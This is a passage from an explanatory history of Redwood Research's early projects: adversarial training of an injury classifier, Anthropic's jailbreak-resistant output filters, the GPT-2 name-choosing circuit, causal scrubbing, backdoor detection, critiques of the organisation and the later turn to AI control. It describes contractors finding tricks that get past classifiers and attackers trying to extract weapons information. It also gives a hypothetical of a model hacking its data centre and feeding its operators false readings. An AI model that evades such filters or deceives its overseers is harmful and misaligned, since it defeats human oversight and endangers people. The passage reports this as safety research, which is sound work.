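Redwood called the project neither a success nor a convincing negative result. It had set out to build a classifier that nobody could break, and people could still break it. But it had also made enough avoidable mistakes that the failure says little about whether adversarial training can work. Ziegler's account of what to change was specific:

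- Contractors had been told to get the lowest score they could while keeping the passage injurious, so they naturally wrote borderline cases, such as a throat slit the day before and mentioned only indirectly. Redwood should have rewarded them for the most blatant injuries that still got through.
- Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, and many of them found a simple trick and repeated it. Frequent retraining would have forced them to look elsewhere.
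- The definition of injury was too broad. Ziegler told Filan that he would now judge success by a narrow definition and train on a wider one, which leaves a margin for error.

The biggest change was to the task itself. A classifier could fail because it didn't understand the story, and using a larger model would have reduced these failures without teaching researchers much about alignment. Shlegeris had anticipated this problem in 2021, when he proposed not counting a failure if the generator also didn't understand that somebody had been hurt. Ziegler now wanted tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false readings. Such a model would already be able to avoid the catastrophe by not causing it.

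He suggested counting only vividly described injuries, and training the generator itself instead of a filter. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill. Meanwhile, Redwood moved to much simpler tasks that a computer could check, such as whether a string of brackets balances, so experiments didn't have to wait for contractors. In 2023, critics argued over whether the injury project had been worth choosing.

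### Output filters in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now use classifiers to filter what their models write. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to prevent a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in such a field. Attackers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on an early version without finding one, but that version also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and required 23.7 per cent more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes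 a system that refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline classifier. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These filters reject far less harmless text than Redwood's did, but Redwood counted a single bad sentence as a catastrophe, and the 2025 system failed by that standard because attackers extracted some harmful information.

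## The turn to interpretability and later judgments of the strategy

Interpretability became a main line of Redwood's research within months of the AMA, but the thread barely mentioned it. Apart from a mention of transparency in Redwood's opening post, the topic came up only when a reader asked whether alignment should become a standard academic subject, as interpretability already was. Shlegeris answered that he was "fairly excited about some work on interpretability" in academia, but he was pessimistic about recruiting academics this way because funders who had tried it had generally found it difficult. He thought employing researchers directly or making specific grants might work better.

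Nobody in the AMA asked whether Redwood meant to do interpretability work itself. Redwood's opening post quoted part of an introductory document, and that part mentions no interpretability project. In a later hiring post, Redwood still directed applicants to the injury project for a description of its current work. The AMA is therefore poor evidence that Redwood already planned what it did next. The quoted part did say that Redwood meant to ask, of any class of techniques, whether it would help align highly capable systems or was "a dead end." About a year later, Redwood was asking this about interpretability.

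Shlegeris and Greenblatt date the change of direction to late 2021. Redwood had decided that the injury project had gone pretty well, and it split its research between adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that judgment of the project was premature. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the inner workings of small language models, and Christiano thought interpretability was a reasonable choice. Shlegeris also believed it suited him, because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts.

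Greenblatt started by working on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, and for a while he did not work with models. People at Redwood thought that the Alignment Research Center might make a lot of theoretical progress within a couple of months. It didn't, and Greenblatt's own theoretical work made no progress. He then moved to interpretability.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, supplies the last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", which a simple rule produces by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The researchers chose the task partly because such a rule exists.

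They measured the model's preference as the difference between the scores, or logits, that it gives the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" *e*^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as "John".

The researchers concentrated on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. To test a head, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced that head's contribution with its contribution to a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model lost much of its preference for "Mary", the head had been carrying relevant information. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed them.

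This led them to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Two heads lowered the preference for the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, that preference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that don't normally copy the name started doing so.

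Wang and colleagues then tested the explanation as a whole. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, so that only the circuit could carry information about the names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that reduce this preference, came even closer to the full model, so high performance alone couldn't show that an explanation was complete.

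A complete explanation should also break in the same way as the model does. If *F* is the average preference for the right name, *M* the whole model and *C* the circuit, then for every set *K* of heads in the circuit,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. It was small when the researchers removed heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which happens to be 87 per cent of the model's original score. Removing one of those sets affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the researchers had missed something important. They had also left the model's other main components, the MLP layers, unexplained. The model can't do the task at all if you disable every MLP layer after the first.

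The explanation did yield a successful prediction. Since the model relies on spotting the repeated name, the researchers also repeated the other name, by putting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding an extra "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

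Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) treats it as a benchmark for a newer method, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood also wanted a general test for explanations, so that checking one would depend less on a researcher's judgment. Any explanation of a model implies that certain changes to the model's internals will make no difference. Causal scrubbing randomly makes as many of those changes as possible and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

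Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces the method with a toy program that takes three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose someone proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. There is also a part C, which supposedly doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. One round of the test might start from the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes:

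1. Start at D. If the explanation is right, any other input with the same answer should do just as well here. Draw one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
2. Go back to A, which needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3. Draw (9, 2, 6). Only the 9 should matter to A, so take the other two numbers from an unrelated input and give A (9, 7, 1).
3. Do the same for B, which needs a second number of 3 or less. Draw (1, 2, 9), keep the 2, and give B (6, 2, 5).
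4. Give C any input at all.
5. Let D combine the results, and compare its answer with the right one for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is correct, A produces a yes, B produces a no, and D answers yes. That is the right answer, although no part of the program received the original input. But suppose A really checks the third number. Then it receives a 1 and produces a no, B also produces a no, and the program gets the answer wrong. Over many rounds, errors like this lower the average.

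Earlier researchers often tested a component by setting its output to zero or, as Wang and colleagues did, to an average. Redwood Research objected that this can push a model into states it would never normally enter. Values taken from other real inputs look normal but carry no information about the current input.

Redwood tried the method on a small model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Under the proposed explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed model did as well as the intact one, and 0 per cent that it did no better than the model's answers shuffled at random.

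| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---:|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third gets its information | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Redwood measured performance by log loss, a penalty that is especially large for confident mistakes. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, the shuffled answers' was 4.30, and the scrubbed model's, under the full explanation, was 1.22:

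1 − (1.22 − 0.0003) / 4.30 ≈ 0.72.

But about 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and gave every string a 26 per cent chance would have a loss of only 0.57. The explanation had some value, since the scrubbed model got 82 per cent of its answers right, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". Still, an explanation can reach "72 per cent recovered" even when the scrubbed model's probabilities are worse than a constant guess.

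The second test concerned "induction" in a two-layer language model. Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, so if "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, the model predicts "B". The standard simple account recovered 35 per cent of performance. Redwood raised this to 86 per cent by adding more routes that information could take. This test is probably the stronger evidence for the method's value, because it showed that a popular explanation was seriously incomplete and helped the researchers improve it.

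A good causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that an explanation is true. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* criticizes the method for being unable to distinguish between two explanations that always give the same output. A commenter replied that this is a problem only if the explanation leaves out the intermediate steps. For example, if an explanation spells out the procedure a model uses to sort a list, a model that uses a different procedure should fail the test.

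### Second thoughts

In 2022 Redwood expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work. By about December, Shlegeris doubted that the work was worth doing. He remembers growing more sceptical during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, as he thought about what it would mean to understand a model.

Some of the doubt came from causal scrubbing, Redwood's own test. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the team applied it to a variety of explanations that researchers had published over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had tried to work out how very small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this task because it accounts for a relatively large share of such models' errors, whereas Wang and colleagues had picked a task with a neat solution. He found a huge number of small rules,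 some depending on details like capital letters, and no simple way to write them down. He concluded that researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation.

Most of Greenblatt's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it, and he acknowledges that results from such small models may not fully carry over to larger ones. The team also looked for safety problems that could be solved only by looking inside a model, but most of the problems it considered seemed to have an easier solution. In a project on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple methods beat the team's more elaborate ones, and the team took too long to find this out. Shlegeris had warned about this mistake in the AMA.

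Other teams have since lowered their ambitions too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still study model internals, and Lindsey thinks safety work increasingly needs this, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

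### Critics and a defender

In March 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critics thought Redwood had produced some useful research, but too little for the more than $21 million it had received. About a third of that money went to running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety and longtermist organisations. The critics admired the GPT-2 paper but considered it no more impressive than work by pairs of independent researchers or doctoral students.

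The critics blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine-learning researchers. By their account, the most experienced person on staff had spent four years at OpenAI, which gave them about as much experience as a new PhD graduate. In 2021 Shlegeris had said that the team's expertise suited its projects. The critics thought that more senior staff might have helped Redwood avoid at least two disruptive changes of agenda, in each of which several people lost their jobs. About ten people had left, some in layoffs. The critics also described burnout, dismissals with little warning and work trials of up to four months. These claims are based on confidential interviews, so they are hard to assess. Redwood, which saw a draft, disputed the statement that its leaders did not prioritize work culture and diversity.

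The critics also worried about Redwood's closeness to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Besides Karnofsky's roles at both organisations, they reported personal relationships between Redwood's leaders and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. Many Open Philanthropy staff also worked at Constellation. The critics suspected that these ties had made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge Redwood impartially, but they didn't show that this had led to any particular mistaken grant.

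The critics called the injury project's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, and the best classifiers were still wrong more than half the time on a standard test that made barely visible changes to the pictures. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, since its attackers could write anything. The critics argued that a more thorough literature review and some conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

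Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, replied that you could make almost any ambitious project sound obviously doomed after it failed, and that people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but executed badly. It took on two ambitious goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that depended on human judgment, when it mostly cared about the first. After the paper, Redwood moved to simpler tasks, but it spent several months on them when one or two should have been enough to see that the approach wasn't working.

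Steinhardt was not a neutral observer, since he had advised Redwood on the follow-up work and co-written the GPT-2 paper. But he partly supported the critics, recalling that the team had once been stuck for a few weeks on what was really a standard problem in the literature. He rated Shlegeris above most people with machine-learning PhDs, stronger on concepts but weaker at experiments, and some of the critics said this had changed their minds. They also agreed that choosing the problem had not been the mistake, which left a narrower disagreement about how much reading to do before starting. Steinhardt's account of the execution is more convincing because he could say what went wrong and roughly how long it took, but more reading might have prevented some of the delays he described.

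### Redwood's verdict on itself

Shlegeris largely agrees about the injury project. In the podcast, which Redwood released in January 2026, he says it went "kind of surprisingly badly". He wishes the team had assumed that its first paper would be poor and had started with something it could finish in a month. He had asked an Anthropic researcher whether the project had helped with the company's later output filters, and the researcher said it had not had much influence. That is a serious failure by the standard Redwood set in 2021, when it hoped AI companies would pick up its methods.

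He goes further on interpretability and says that what Redwood should have done is "not do interpretability, basically". He had picked the field partly because he liked inventing mathematical concepts, but that turned out not to be the most important skill. He now thinks Redwood's strength was working out what to do when time is short, resources are limited and an AI company is behaving recklessly. Interpretability made little use of that strength, because its most ambitious version aims to remove the need for compromises under those conditions. If Redwood was going to study model internals at all, he would have started with the simplest experiments that nobody had run. Greenblatt puts more of the blame on poor research judgment, such as not knowing when to give up on an approach.

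Later in 2023 Redwood turned to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they are misaligned. Shlegeris and Greenblatt consider that work much more successful, which probably affects how they judge the earlier work. Shlegeris still thinks the GPT-2 paper helped the field, if only by showing that models can be messier than researchers would like, and he believes interpretability research can be worthwhile for more modest purposes. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and does too little of the very ambitious research that would obviously matter if it worked.
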